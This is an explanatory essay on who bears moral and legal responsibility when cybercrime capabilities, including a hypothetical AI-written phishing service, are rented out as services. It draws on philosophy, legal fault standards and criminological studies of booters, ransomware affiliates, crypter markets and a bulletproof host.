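# Who is responsible when harmful AI capability is rented out as a service

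## What is being rented, and what would it mean for no one to be responsible?

Crime as a service is the sale or rental of a criminal capability to customers who then use it themselves. When the crime is digital, people also call it cybercrime-as-a-service. The customer needs money and a target but little skill, because someone else builds and maintains the tool. In *Regulating AI to Combat Tech-Crimes*, Fiorinelli and Zucca (2025) argue that the trade has grown because selling such services is often more profitable and less risky than committing the crimes oneself.

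The arrangement spreads a single crime over several people and companies. Some of them are ordinary businesses, and one of those may now be a company that runs an AI model. When a victim loses money, each of them can blame another. Philosophers and lawyers have both studied what follows from that, mostly separately and in different terms.

### One theft, six parties

Mailroom is an invented phishing service, similar in outline to real ones, including some that run on AI models. Phishing means tricking people into entering their passwords on a fake sign-in page. Mailroom has a hundred customers, and one of them uses it to get the password of a bookkeeper at a small building firm, then takes $50,000 from the firm's account.

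| Party | Part in Mailroom | Monthly income from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Runs an AI model and sells access to it; the model writes the messages | $400, from the developer |
| Developer | Wraps the model in an email-marketing tool, using an agent framework (software that lets an AI model plan steps and use tools on a user's behalf) | $1,000, from the operator |
| Operator | Runs Mailroom and sells subscriptions | $20,000, from a hundred customers at $200 each |
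| Host | Supplies the servers | $150, from the operator |
| Payment firm | Collects the subscriptions | $600, a 3 per cent fee |
| Customer | Pays the subscription and picks the victims | Whatever he steals |

The model provider, the developer, the host and the payment firm each supply part of the service. After paying them, the operator keeps about $18,000 a month. The model provider's $400 covers the work for all hundred customers, so it earned about $4 from the one who robbed the building firm. Nobody at the provider has heard of Mailroom, because the provider's contract is with the developer. If the developer had used an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, there would be no provider in the chain and no account for it to close. This section leaves open for now what the developer knows, because much of the question of responsibility depends on it.

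Suppliers like these may not suspect anything. *Entanglement* (2022), a study of internet marketing forum members' connections to cybercrime, cites earlier research in which criminal groups hired IT workers who did not always recognise the work as criminal. The service was legal, but the groups used it for crime. According to *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of how cybercriminals take up generative AI, organisation, administration and entrepreneurship matter more to their success than coding does. Criminal businesses also buy legal products, such as finance software and server-management tools, for the same purposes as honest firms, and the seller often cannot tell from the order which kind of firm placed it.

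### Bought once or kept running

Mailroom's customer could have bought a phishing kit instead of renting a service. Microsoft's security researchers distinguished the two in their 2021 account of BulletProofLink, a phishing business active since 2018. A kit is a package of files that the buyer pays for once and must set up and run himself. With phishing-as-a-service, the operator builds and hosts the phishing site and passes the stolen passwords to the customer. BulletProofLink sold both. It charged as much as $800 a month for the full service and about $50 for a single hosted link, ran a customer support desk, and gave new customers 10 per cent off for signing up to its newsletter.

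One reason to rent out a tool instead of selling copies is that copies can leak. When the source code of Zeus, a program for stealing banking details, leaked, selling copies was no longer profitable, and Zeus-as-a-service replaced it. Collier, Clayton and colleagues give this example in *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, a study of the people who maintain such services. They interviewed administrators of booters, websites that flood a chosen target with traffic for a fee, and read archives of criminal forums. They found that most of the work was drudgery, such as system administration, bug-fixing, account-keeping and answering sales queries.

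The routine work of running a service bears on who is responsible because it keeps the operator involved. Someone who sells a kit may never hear of it again, but Mailroom's operator is still at work on the day of the theft. In a sense, so are the host, the payment firm and the model provider, any of which could end its part by closing an account. The operator also has a say in what customers do. In a 2020 post on the Light Blue Touchpaper blog, the Cambridge researchers say an operator's chores include dealing with bans from hosting companies and, in many cases, enforcing the service's own rules of use. An operator that enforces rules when it suits the business will have trouble arguing, as operators do, that it can't control its customers' conduct.

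### Many hands and unforeseeable machines

Philosophers have offered two main accounts of how nobody can be responsible for a harm, and they developed both with honest institutions in mind.

The older one is the problem of many hands. The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to ascribe responsibility for the result to any of them. The usual responses are to blame whoever is at the top or the institution as a whole, but Thompson thought both distort what responsibility means. He preferred to ask of each person whether their act or omission helped cause the outcome, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

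Thompson returned to the subject in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) and argued that the problem shrinks when the question is more specific. Perhaps nobody in particular caused "an oil spill", but somebody failed to take the usual safety precautions on the well. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than it seems. An executive can be responsible without having foreseen a subordinate's specific lapse, if it was the sort of lapse that any competent official knows to expect. Thompson concedes that the harm may still be greater than all the blame people deserve for it. Mailroom shows the same disproportion in money, between four dollars of model access and $50,000.

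Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to computing in 1996, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, updates her argument. Software companies divide decisions among many staff. Their engineers build on modules that other people wrote, and the finished program depends on other programs and on hardware, any of which may have failed. Machine learning adds a layer, because a developer can take a large model that another company trained for general purposes and put it to a narrow use which that company never specified. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing such harms as a technical problem that people can solve. Another barrier Nissenbaum described fits Mailroom's suppliers well. Software firms keep ownership of their products but disclaim liability through terms of service that users click past.

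The second account, in *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), is about machines. It starts from a condition most people accept, that a person is responsible for something only if they had control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through the manual. If someone burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

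This arrangement fails for a machine that keeps learning while in use, because its rules change after it leaves the manufacturer. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses a meeting and the company loses a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. Matthias concludes that nobody can justly be held responsible for what the lift did, because nobody had enough control over it. In a footnote, he allows that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

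This argument applies less to crime than one might expect. Nobody aimed the lift at the executive, but Mailroom's customer wanted the bookkeeper's password and got it. He is no less guilty because no human foresaw the exact wording of the message. The argument is stronger for the model provider, which can truthfully say that it could not have predicted this message to this bookkeeper. But Thompson's point about ignorance applies here, because the provider only had to foresee that some people would use its model for fraud, and any competent provider expects that.

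Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps. His is a gap in culpability, or blame for wrongdoing, and they point out that bureaucracies and corporations produced it before learning machines existed. They add a gap in moral accountability, where people can no longer explain their actions to one another; a gap in public accountability, where citizens cannot get an explanation from public bodies; and a gap in active responsibility, where people who ought to prevent harm do not realise they have that duty, or lack the ability or the will to carry it out. Their example of the last is a technology manager who sincerely believes that limiting the damage her products do is not her job. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) is more radical and calls the current concept of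 responsibility gaps defective.

### Four ways for no one to answer

The philosophers classify responsibility gaps by which moral response is missing. The building firm has a more practical interest in what stops anyone from being held responsible for its $50,000 loss. There are four possible obstacles, each with its own remedy.

Sometimes no one may be at fault. Matthias gives the case of a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a signal delay of twenty minutes, and loses it in a hole. Society blames nobody and shares the cost. The theft from the building firm cannot be faultless, because the customer intended it. Mailroom's parts could cause a faultless harm only if no criminals were involved. Suppose an honest shop uses the developer's tool, the model drafts a clumsy payment reminder that reads like a bank's warning, and an alarmed recipient closes an account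 and is harmed as a result. Everyone may have taken proper care. The philosophers Simpson and Müller would accept such a loss without holding anyone responsible, as people accept that a bridge will occasionally collapse even though its builders took every reasonable precaution. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that this comes close to begging the question, because the dispute is about whether anyone can set standards of reasonable care for AI, as engineers have for bridges.

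It could also mean that someone is at fault but no law covers what they did. Fiorinelli and Zucca observe that neither European cybercrime legislation nor the EU's AI Act directly addresses the criminal misuse of generative AI. This gap doesn't protect Mailroom's customer, because fraud is a crime whatever tool wrote the email. The developer's liability is less certain. Suppose he guessed what the operator was doing and kept collecting his licence fee, in a country that punishes helpers only if they intend the crime. People might well blame him, but prosecutors would have nothing to charge him with.

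Other wrongdoers are covered by the law but cannot be found or cannot pay. Mailroom's operator lives in a country that does not extradite and rents from a bulletproof host, one that promises to ignore complaints and police requests. The customer signed up under a false name and has spent the money. Both are plainly guilty, but that does not help the building firm. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an old version of this problem at sea, where a ship's owner might be abroad behind a string of shell companies. Maritime law lets the claimant sue the ship itself, and a court can sell it to pay the judgment. The paper proposes something similar for an AI agent that earns its own server fees and outlives its owner, so that a court could seize the agent's funds. Nissenbaum warned against treating computers as culprits, and compared it to blaming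 the bullet for a shooting. Seizure can survive that objection if courts use it only to collect money, but it will not help a victim when the agent's account is nearly empty.

The last obstacle is that the parties who could have prevented the harm had no duty to. Common-law courts do not generally require one person to protect another from a third person's crime unless a special relationship exists. Mailroom's host could have switched the service off in a minute, but if the law does not require it to monitor its servers, not monitoring them is no fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's gap in active responsibility is similar, but they mostly have in mind people who fail to see or meet an obligation they really have, whereas the host has no legal obligation. Thompson's remedy for organisations would work here too. He would name particular overseers in advance, which would give them a duty they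 could be at fault for neglecting and make clear whom to blame after the next failure.

These obstacles apply to each party separately. In a single theft, the customer may be untraceable, the developer beyond the reach of the statute, and the host under no duty. The theft leaves no one answerable only if all six parties escape responsibility, for whatever reasons. Dividing the work therefore creates more excuses, but also more people a court or regulator can turn to.

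### Degrees of fault, and whose wrong it is

Whether a supplier escapes responsibility often depends on how much fault the law requires. Lawyers commonly use five standards, which can be illustrated by varying the facts about Mailroom's host. The host acts with intent if its owner wants the thefts to succeed, say because he takes a cut. He acts with knowledge if he doesn't want them to succeed but renews the lease after the police show him what the server does. He is reckless if he sees a serious risk and takes it anyway, for example by leaving a pile of complaints unopened though he suspects they are true. He is negligent if he suspects nothing because he never thought to check for complaints, when a reasonable owner in his position would have been suspicious. Strict liability requires no fault, so if a statute made hosts refund the victims of any fraud run from their servers, even the most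 careful host would have to pay.

Most serious crimes require intent, knowledge or recklessness, while civil claims for compensation usually require only negligence. A host can therefore be acquitted of a crime and still lose a lawsuit over the same server, provided it owed the victim a duty of care.

A court must also decide whose wrong it is judging. A bank robber has primary liability, which is liability for his own wrong. The friend who knowingly drives the getaway car has secondary liability, which is liability for helping or encouraging someone else's wrong. In the theft from the building firm, the customer is the robber and the operator is the driver. But a real operator can be both. Microsoft found that BulletProofLink kept copies of the passwords that its customers' victims had typed in, which made it a thief as well as a helper. Legislators can also make supplying a criminal tool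 an offence in itself, whether or not anyone uses it, so that the supplier is liable for its own wrong. An ordinary host or model provider doesn't steal or sell tools made for crime, so a prosecutor would usually have to rely on secondary liability, and the argument would be largely about what its staff knew.

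## How is crime sold as a service, and how much of it really is?

Mailroom's operator finds a supplier for each part of the work and assembles the parts into a business, which makes the division of labour look easy. For more than a decade, researchers have been checking how far real criminals do this by counting advertisements on criminal markets, reading forum archives and studying databases seized by police. They found services on sale at most stages of a digital crime, but often fewer than industry reports had suggested.

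### How the work came to be divided

A spammer who works alone has to find a way to send the emails, get hold of mailing lists, build a shop website, rent hosting, register domain names, take payments, deliver the goods and answer customers. *Towards Automatic Discovery of Cybercrime Supply Chains* (Bhalerao, Aliapoulios and colleagues, 2018) uses this list to explain why criminals specialise, since few people are good at all of these jobs.

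The trade in stolen card data split up in this way, as the computer scientist Christin (2018) described in testimony to a US House committee. Some people broke the stolen data into lots small enough for individual resale. Others sold related services, such as supplying money mules (people who receive stolen money and pass it on), without handling the data. Buyers and sellers met on forums. In 2014 Europol's *Crime Areas* described a Russian-language forum for card fraud with over 13,000 members and almost 4,000 visitors a day. Dark-web marketplaces came next. These hidden shopping sites hold a buyer's payment until the goods arrive and publish reviews of the sellers.

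Most digital crimes for profit need the same few kinds of work. Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018), in *Plug and Prey?*, examined eight criminal business models, including ransomware, card fraud and fake technical support. In each, someone has to develop the tool or website, distribute it to victims, take over the victim's device or account, and cash out, or turn the result into spendable money. Hosting supports several of these stages.

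*Malware Finances and Operations* (Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley, 2023) gives prices along one such chain, for infostealers, which are programs that copy passwords and other personal data from a victim's computer. In 2022 it cost $125 to $200 a month to rent one. The renter could infect computers and sell the data on Genesis Market, a site specialising in such sales, where the median price for access to one victim was $5. On another site, which sold stolen accounts one at a time, the median was $7. At $5 a victim, a renter paying $200 a month had to sell access to about 40 victims to cover the rent, before any commission. The study also found the same victims in data that malware networks had given away on forums and in Genesis Market listings, which connected two stages of the trade that earlier work had linked only by circumstantial evidence. The person who empties a victim's account may be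 several sales away from whoever wrote the malware.

### Ransomware and its affiliates

Ransomware is malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The best-known ransomware services earn money mainly by taking a share of each ransom. They call their customers affiliates, a word from online marketing, where an affiliate earns a commission for bringing in business.

In a typical ransomware attack, the operator writes and maintains the malware and runs a website where victims negotiate and pay in cryptocurrency. It often runs a second site where it threatens to publish stolen files. It recruits affiliates, sometimes after checking their reputation on criminal forums. An affiliate picks a company and breaks into its network or buys a way in from an access broker, who specialises in getting into networks and selling entry to them. The affiliate then copies and locks the files. Once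 the victim pays, the operator and the affiliate divide the money and launder their shares, perhaps through another paid service.

In an indictment unsealed in May 2024, US prosecutors alleged that the developer of LockBit, a large service, normally kept 20 per cent of each ransom and the affiliate got the other 80 per cent. They alleged that the developer's share had come to at least $100 million. The affiliate would have to pay any access broker out of its own share. According to a 2023 advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, LockBit let affiliates collect the ransom and pass on the operator's cut, whereas other services paid themselves before paying the affiliate.

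Mailroom's operator earns $200 a month from a customer whether the customer steals $50,000 or nothing, but a ransomware operator on commission earns only when a victim pays. The ransomware operator therefore wants each extortion to succeed, which puts it close to the plainest case of intent described earlier, the host who takes a cut.

### Counting the advertisements

Van Wegberg and colleagues reasoned that criminals, like legitimate firms, decide whether to make or buy each part of their work. Economists expect firms to buy when a product is so standard that one seller can easily replace another. Dark-web markets, where strangers make single anonymous purchases, suit such products. If cybercrime has become a set of standard parts, those markets should sell them.

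The study covered 44,000 listings and over 564,000 transactions on eight markets between 2011 and 2017, excluding drugs, which make up most of the trade. Buyers' reviews served as a minimum count of sales. About 30 per cent of the listings offered something that other criminals could use in their business, and these fell into ten categories.

| What the listings offered | Listings | Revenue, 2011–2017 |
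|---|---|---|
| Cashing out, including stolen card details | 12,125 | $7,864,000 |
| Website building, proxies and hijacked servers | 664 | $286,000 |
| Email lists and spam services | 550 | $97,000 |
| Phone lines and accounts | 261 | $75,000 |
| Malware, including ransomware | 310 | $58,000 |
| Botnets (networks of hijacked computers) | 125 | $47,000 |
| Exploits (code that uses a software flaw) | 115 | $18,000 |
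| Remote-access tools | 105 | $16,000 |
| Malicious phone apps | 144 | $13,000 |
| Hosting | 20 | $1,000 |

Cashing out brought in about 93 per cent of the money, and much of that category was stolen card numbers, which are goods rather than a service. The other nine categories together earned about $610,000 in six years. By comparison, the FBI put ransomware takings at over $1 billion in 2016 alone. The researchers found no offers in their sample for some components, including customer support for victims. They argued that if anyone could build a ransomware business from cheap parts, the profits would have drawn in newcomers and the trade in parts would have surged, but it grew more slowly than that. They inferred that some parts of the business must be hard to buy, and their best guess was customer support, meaning the work of guiding inexperienced victims through a payment.

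However, these markets are a poor place to look for rentals. Van Wegberg and colleagues point out that subscriptions, affiliate programmes and services in languages other than English are poorly suited to one-off anonymous sales. Their count therefore leaves out ransomware affiliates and many booter subscriptions. Their figures are good evidence that few criminals bought standard parts in one-off sales, but much weaker evidence about how many rented a service.

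*Measuring Cybercrime as a Service (CaaS) Offerings in a Cybercrime Forum* (Akyazi, van Eeten and Gañán, 2021) examines Hack Forums, a large English-language forum on the open web where sellers can keep up a relationship with buyers. The forum's market section held 1.1 million discussion threads from November 2007 to December 2018. The researchers counted an offer as a service if the seller rented out infrastructure, committed a crime to order, or kept running or supporting a product after selling it. Help with installation alone didn't count. This is roughly the distinction made earlier between a phishing kit and a phishing service. The researchers labelled several hundred opening posts by hand and trained software to classify the rest.

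About 16 per cent of the opening posts concerned criminal services and only 3 per cent concerned criminal products, so most criminal offers were for services. But the researchers looked for 28 known types of service and found enough evidence for only nine. Botnets, web traffic (a category that includes booters) and "reputation escalation", which covers paid-for followers and likes, made up over 60 per cent of the service offers. The mix barely changed in eleven years, and the researchers found no growth. Much of the rest of the market, such as a post advertising a wireless dog-fence collar, had little to do with hacking.

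The count of nine could easily miss rare services among the other million posts. Fourteen of the missing types never appeared in the 662 posts that the researchers labelled from a random sample of 12,000, and five more appeared too rarely to train the software on. For each type of service, at least half of the offers sent the buyer to a private message or chat app, where outsiders could not see whether a sale followed.

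An advertisement shows that somebody wants to sell a product, but not whether other criminals use it in their own business. Bhalerao and colleagues wrote software to look for such links in forum posts. It sorted the posts into product categories, picked out replies in which a user seemed to have bought something, and then looked for people who had bought one thing and later sold another. One user bought a service that promised Twitter followers and later sold a "pre-made" account with 2,000 of them. Sellers of such accounts supplied romance scammers, a link that earlier work on those scams had missed.

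When the researchers checked the software's links by hand, 36 per cent on Hack Forums and 58 per cent on Antichat, a Russian-language forum, were real supply links or resales. Without the step that looked for purchases, the figures were 13 and 36 per cent. The method works better for finding unknown connections than for measuring a market. The percentages show how often the software was right, not how much of the forums' trade ran through such chains, and the researchers could not estimate how many links they had missed. After they stopped counting prolific traders many times over, the total for Hack Forums was only 119 links, genuine and mistaken together, from more than 14,000 posts.

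### Two services up close

A booter that police took down in early 2016 shows how small a criminal service can be. Musotto and Wall (2020), in *More Amazon than Mafia*, got anonymised records of the site, which they call StressSquadZ, from a security company. It had one owner, two other administrators and sixteen active members who answered questions on its forum. Customers could choose among 16 plans, from a $1.99 trial to a $249.99 lifetime membership.

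The forum had 1,451 members, but only 285 of them bought anything and only 127 seem to have launched an attack. The trial plan accounted for 183 of the 359 payments and brought in $364, while the 14 purchases of the most expensive plans brought in about $1,370. Altogether the booter took $4,067. Musotto and Wall call this its monthly peak, but their list of plans gives it as the total for all payments, in which case the business earned even less. They also sort the customers into amateurs, skilled non-professionals and professionals, largely by how much each paid, which is a shaky measure of skill because a rich beginner would count as a professional. It is clearer that the site sold attacks much as an online shop sells goods, with a cheap offer to attract customers and a help desk to keep them.

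Musotto and Wall cite far higher estimates for other booters, about $6,000 a month for one and almost $25,000 for another. Running such a site is also tedious, as Collier and colleagues found in the interviews described earlier.

*Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (Jeannot, Marion and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more professional market. It examines 491 discussion threads about crypters, tools that disguise malware so that antivirus programs do not recognise it. The threads date from January 2020 to August 2025 and come from exploit.in, a mainly Russian-speaking forum that charges $200 to register. Crypters almost have to be sold as a service, because a disguise stops working once antivirus companies learn to spot it, and buyers therefore pay for constant renewal, sometimes every day.

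Crypter sellers charged anywhere from $5 for a single file, through an automated shop on the chat app Telegram, to $3,000 a month for a subscription with a web panel and customer support. Some worked by hand for a few clients. Others sold the tool itself, or its source code, to people who wanted to run it themselves or open a rival service. Because criminals can't sue a supplier who cheats them, the forums had their own safeguards. Moderators could close a seller's thread until he paid a deposit, typically $500 to $1,500, and they urged buyers to pay through a guarantor, who held the money and settled disputes. These safeguards didn't work very well, judging by experienced members, who reckoned that most crypter sellers were swindlers or sold poor goods.

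Some buyers gave up on the market and advertised for a developer to work only for them, at $5,000 to $15,000 a month. They complained that public services were too slow, too unstable or shared among too many customers. Van Wegberg and colleagues had described this choice between making and buying. Some services may rarely appear in listings partly because the criminals who need them most prefer to employ someone. Jeannot and colleagues could see only advertised prices, though, and could not confirm how much anyone sold.

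### Work bought on lawful markets

The lists may also be short because criminals don't need to buy everything from other criminals, as *Entanglement* suggests in discussing the dark-web and Hack Forums studies. A fraud needs a website, some translated text and a supply of visitors, and none of that work has to be secret. The paper cites a Dutch study of five police investigations in which criminals had sought out IT experts. In three of the five, the collaboration was based on a lawful business relationship.

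The study's own evidence comes from a public forum about internet marketing with over 400,000 registered members. The researchers began with the leaked private chats of three people who ran websites offering cracked Android apps. For a time in 2017 and 2018, the downloads contained malware for stealing bank details, and the three were paid for each installation. The malware was part of a botnet that had infected nearly 800,000 Russian phones. The three were amateurs who tried any scheme, legal or not, that might make money from their sites. On the marketing forum they did ordinary business. One of them ordered texts for his websites from a member who advertised writing, and nothing suggests that the writer knew what the sites were for.

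To see how common such connections were, the researchers searched known cybercrime forums for the marketing forum's usernames, and matched at least 7.2 per cent of its users. Most of these people had posted little on the crime forums, and they behaved much like everyone else on the marketing forum. The figure is rough, because two strangers can share a username and careful criminals will change theirs. Commenting on a crime forum also isn't a crime, so the study shows that the two populations overlap but doesn't establish how much criminal work changed hands on the marketing forum.

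Which explanation is right affects who is to blame. If a criminal group can't buy part of its work and has to recruit a member or employee to do it, that person probably learns what the group does and shares its guilt. If the group buys that part from an ordinary freelancer, the work is just as divided, but the freelancer may be innocent. In the second case, a search of criminal markets will miss many of the people involved, and they would never come up in a prosecution for selling criminal tools, so a short list of criminal services doesn't show that few people are involved.

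It is also hard to tell who is innocent and who is pretending. According to research quoted in *Entanglement*, even a worker who sees the criminal purpose of a job can deny it later. That denial is hard to believe from a web designer who copied a bank's sign-in page, but plausible from one who built an ordinary online shop. In cases between these two, a court would want to know what the client asked for, how he paid, and whether anything he said should have made the worker suspicious. The developer in Mailroom is one of these in-between cases. His email-marketing tool is lawful and would not turn up in a search of criminal forums.

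### A bulletproof host and its lawful suppliers

Hosting shows the mixture of guilty and innocent suppliers most clearly, because researchers have studied the internal records of one bulletproof host. Older bulletproof hosts ran their own networks, which were conspicuous because so much crime came from one set of internet addresses. Their successors rented servers from ordinary companies and resold them, which scattered the abuse among honest traffic. MaxiDed, a company registered in Dominica, had adopted this approach by 2011 and later developed it further. In May 2018 Dutch and Thai police took it down and arrested two men, allegedly its owner and its administrator. Dutch investigators recovered the company's database, and *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) analysed seven years of its records.

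MaxiDed, which owned no network, ran an online shop where 14 outside merchants listed servers that they could rent from ordinary hosting companies. Merchants ticked boxes to show which kinds of abuse they would allow on each server. Customers saw only MaxiDed's name and paid in advance. MaxiDed kept a 20 per cent fee, and the merchant rented the server and supplied it. If the hosting company shut down a server after complaints, the customer lost the rest of the rent. MaxiDed would set the customer up again for a charge, and it asked one customer for a $300 "abuse fee". Because the servers could be shut down, "bulletproof" is a misleading word for this business, and Noroozian and colleagues suggest "agile abuse enablers" instead.

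The staff knew that customers used their servers for crime. One customer told them he had been using his server to control hijacked computers and run attack software, and they reinstalled the server for him. Before the takedown, one of the researchers posed as a customer and asked for servers for malware and spam. An employee sent links and explained that the company didn't mention such uses on its public list.

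MaxiDed still earned little from hosting. Its merchants offered 14,931 server packages that allowed abuse, and customers bought only about a fifth of them. Competition kept prices down. The median physical server cost $146 a month with abuse allowed and $95 without, although servers for the riskiest uses cost about three and a half times as much as clean ones. Over seven years MaxiDed took in $3.4 million and kept about $280,000, before paying for staff and offices, and it lost money in its last two years. Its owners did far better from DepFile, a file-sharing site that was a major hub for child sexual abuse material and made about $4.4 million. DepFile rented servers through MaxiDed but never paid its bills, and the researchers speculate that the owners valued the hosting business most for these free servers.

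The servers came from 394 lawful hosting companies. Fifteen of these supplied half of the abuse-tolerant servers that customers bought, and the others supplied about a dozen each, on average, over seven years. Most merchants had no reseller agreement and bought at retail or at auction like any other customer. The researchers checked the public address records for a sample of servers at 22 reputable hosts. In about three-quarters of cases, the records listed no customer to whom the host had passed the address, and none of the records mentioned MaxiDed.

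A host in that position could know about a complaint against one server and act on it. Hosts did act, cutting off between 15 and 23 per cent of the abuse-tolerant servers before the lease ran out, depending on the type of abuse. But a host could not see that the same merchant was also renting from its competitors. The two leading merchants, who together offered 89 per cent of the abuse-tolerant packages, used 134 and 276 hosting companies respectively. These merchants knew what the servers were for and where they came from, and neither their customers nor the hosts could have identified them as merchants for MaxiDed.

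## How do the people who run criminal services explain their own part?

MaxiDed's staff kept renting out servers that they knew customers were using for crime. Criminologists have an old theory about how people can do this and still think well of themselves, and researchers at Cambridge have applied it to the people who run booters. Their findings also bear on lawful suppliers, because if dividing up a crime leads each participant to believe that somebody else is responsible, the honest firms in the chain may believe it too.

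### Excuses that come first

Sykes and Matza (1957), in *Techniques of Neutralization*, argued that young offenders accept the ordinary rules but allow themselves exceptions. They pointed out that many delinquents feel guilty when caught, admire honest people, and have firm views about whom they may not rob. This conflicted with the view, held by many sociologists at the time, that delinquents belonged to a subculture whose values inverted those of respectable society. The criminal law has exceptions too, such as self-defence and insanity, and offenders in effect add some that no court would accept. Such a justification, which lets people do harm while keeping a good opinion of themselves, is called a neutralisation.

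Sykes and Matza described five ways that delinquents justify what they do. A boy who blames his thefts on bad friends or a slum neighbourhood is denying responsibility. If he says he only "borrowed" the car, or that its owner can afford the loss, he is denying the injury. He denies the victim if he says the shopkeeper he robbed was a crook and had it coming. He may condemn his condemners by calling the police corrupt, or appeal to a higher loyalty by saying he couldn't let down a friend. Sykes and Matza added that a victim is easier to deny when he is absent, unknown or abstract. That describes nearly every victim of online crime from the attacker's point of view.

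Sykes and Matza argued that an offender's excuse often comes before the act and makes it possible, although people usually think of excuses as coming afterwards. If they were right, a business arrangement that gives everyone an excuse in advance could lead to crimes that would not otherwise happen.

### What booter operators said

Hutchings and Clayton (2016), in *Exploring the provision of online booter services*, tried to survey every booter operator they could find to learn how people come to run these sites. Between July and September 2014 they identified 63 websites, run by perhaps 40 to 50 people. They opened an account on each and wrote to the owners, mostly through the forms that customers used for billing problems. Invitations reached 51 sites, and thirteen people responded, two of whom ran a site together. Of the ten who gave some details about themselves, nine were aged 16 to 24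 and eight were students.

The question about main motives was the only one that all thirteen answered. Eight said they offered network testing, which lets the owner of a server see how it copes with a flood of traffic. Hutchings and Clayton class this as an appeal to higher loyalties, because the operators presented it as a service to everyone's security. Six mentioned money. One of them said he tried to attract more legitimate customers, but added that "we know where the money comes from".

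The operators' other answers make the claim that customers use the services for testing hard to believe. Six operators estimated who was attacked. On average, they put the share of attacks on individual internet users or organisations at 40 per cent and on game servers at 37 per cent. These figures are rough, because the averages for all the categories add up to more than 100. Hutchings and Clayton concluded that customers mainly attacked systems they did not own. They also cite a study of another booter's leaked records, which showed 48,000 attacks on 11,000 victims in 52 days. Most of that booter's customers were gamers.

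The operators judged selling attacks less harshly than the attacks themselves. Hutchings and Clayton asked them to rate several activities from 1 (totally inappropriate) to 10 (totally appropriate), and asked separately whether each should be illegal.

| Activity | Average rating out of 10 | Said it should be illegal |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the service to anyone who wants it | 7.75 | 1 of 10 |
| Using it against game servers | 4.88 | 3 of 8 |
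| Using it against servers for TeamSpeak, a voice-chat program for gaming teams | 4.00 | 4 of 8 |
| Using it against individual internet users or organisations | 4.88 | 4 of 8 |

Only eight people gave each rating, and they disagreed widely. On selling to anyone, five gave the top score and one gave the lowest. One person moving from one end of the scale to the other would change an average by more than a point, so the exact figures mean little. The gap of about three points fits a belief that the wrong lies in using a service, not in selling it. With a booter, however, the sale and the use are almost the same event, because the customer only chooses a target and the operator's equipment carries out the attack.

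Some operators said they were not to blame. One said that people genuinely needed such tools and that only how they were used could make them illegal. Another said that it wasn't for him to decide whether a customer was acting illegally, and that he had no way to tell. A third argued that the law put responsibility on the end user and that hosting companies should do more to protect their own clients. He also said his lawyer had checked his terms and conditions. Another operator relied on his terms too.

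Another operator said he had nothing to hide because he kept logs and would give them to the police if a customer broke the law. Hutchings and Clayton class this as denial of injury, though it looks more like a way of passing responsibility to the customer. The logs also undermine the claim of ignorance, since an operator who records his customers' attacks can look up their targets. Of the nine operators who answered a question about legality, five believed that providing such a service was legal where they lived, three didn't know, and one thought it was illegal. Many countries' laws cover people who sell attacks as well as people who order them.

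Hutchings and Clayton say that denial of responsibility was the technique operators used most. That ranking is doubtful, because they give no count for it and classify eight of the thirteen operators as appealing to higher loyalties. The two excuses overlap, since an operator who describes a booter as a testing tool can also say that a customer who attacks a stranger has misused it and is at fault.

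It is more telling that these operators denied responsibility at all, because two earlier studies of computer offenders, by Turgeman-Goldschmidt in 2009 and Hutchings in 2013, had found little or no sign of this excuse. Hutchings and Clayton attributed the difference to the type of offence. A booter operator can blame his customers, whereas someone who breaks into a computer himself has nobody else to blame. The operator's claim that somebody else did it also differs from the denial that Sykes and Matza described, in which the boy from the slum says he couldn't help what he did.

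### Illicit infrastructure and shared blame

The Cambridge research on the boredom of running criminal services may explain why this excuse comes so easily. In the 2021 journal version, Collier and colleagues borrow an idea from the sociologist Susan Leigh Star. On this view, a road network is infrastructure only because people repair, police and administer it, so that drivers can take it for granted. Illicit infrastructure is the criminal equivalent. It consists of a shared system that many people can use for their own purposes without building one, and the work that keeps it going. Examples include botnets, forums where criminals advertise, and services that set up awkward malware for people who can't do it themselves.

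Customers with different and even conflicting aims can use the same infrastructure, and they decide what it does. Collier and colleagues argue that this produces a "diffusion of risk and culpability". Administrators can say they only provide a service and never start an attack, while customers can blame the provider and tell themselves that their part was minor. One booter reminded customers in a notice that they were responsible for their actions and had to obey the laws of their own country.

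The same division affects how both sides judge the risk of arrest. Customers tend to think they are too unimportant for the police to bother with, which is generally true. Administrators often think the customers carry all the legal responsibility. That excuse is generally wrong, and it may encourage administrators to take risks they would avoid if they understood their own legal position.

The evidence for the two halves of this pattern is uneven. Collier and colleagues held eleven interviews with people who ran booters, then searched an archive of 25 forums and hundreds of chat channels for discussions of the same work. Their example of shifted blame is the provider's notice. They quote no customer blaming a provider, so that half of the pattern is plausible but has less evidence.

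Operators can also blame other operators. Many newer booters resell the capacity of bigger ones. One provider said he couldn't count on his fingers and toes how many other services relied on his. Another got 70 per cent of his attack power from other sites and said that if the police troubled him, he would send them to those sites. He could therefore blame his suppliers as well as the customers who chose the targets.

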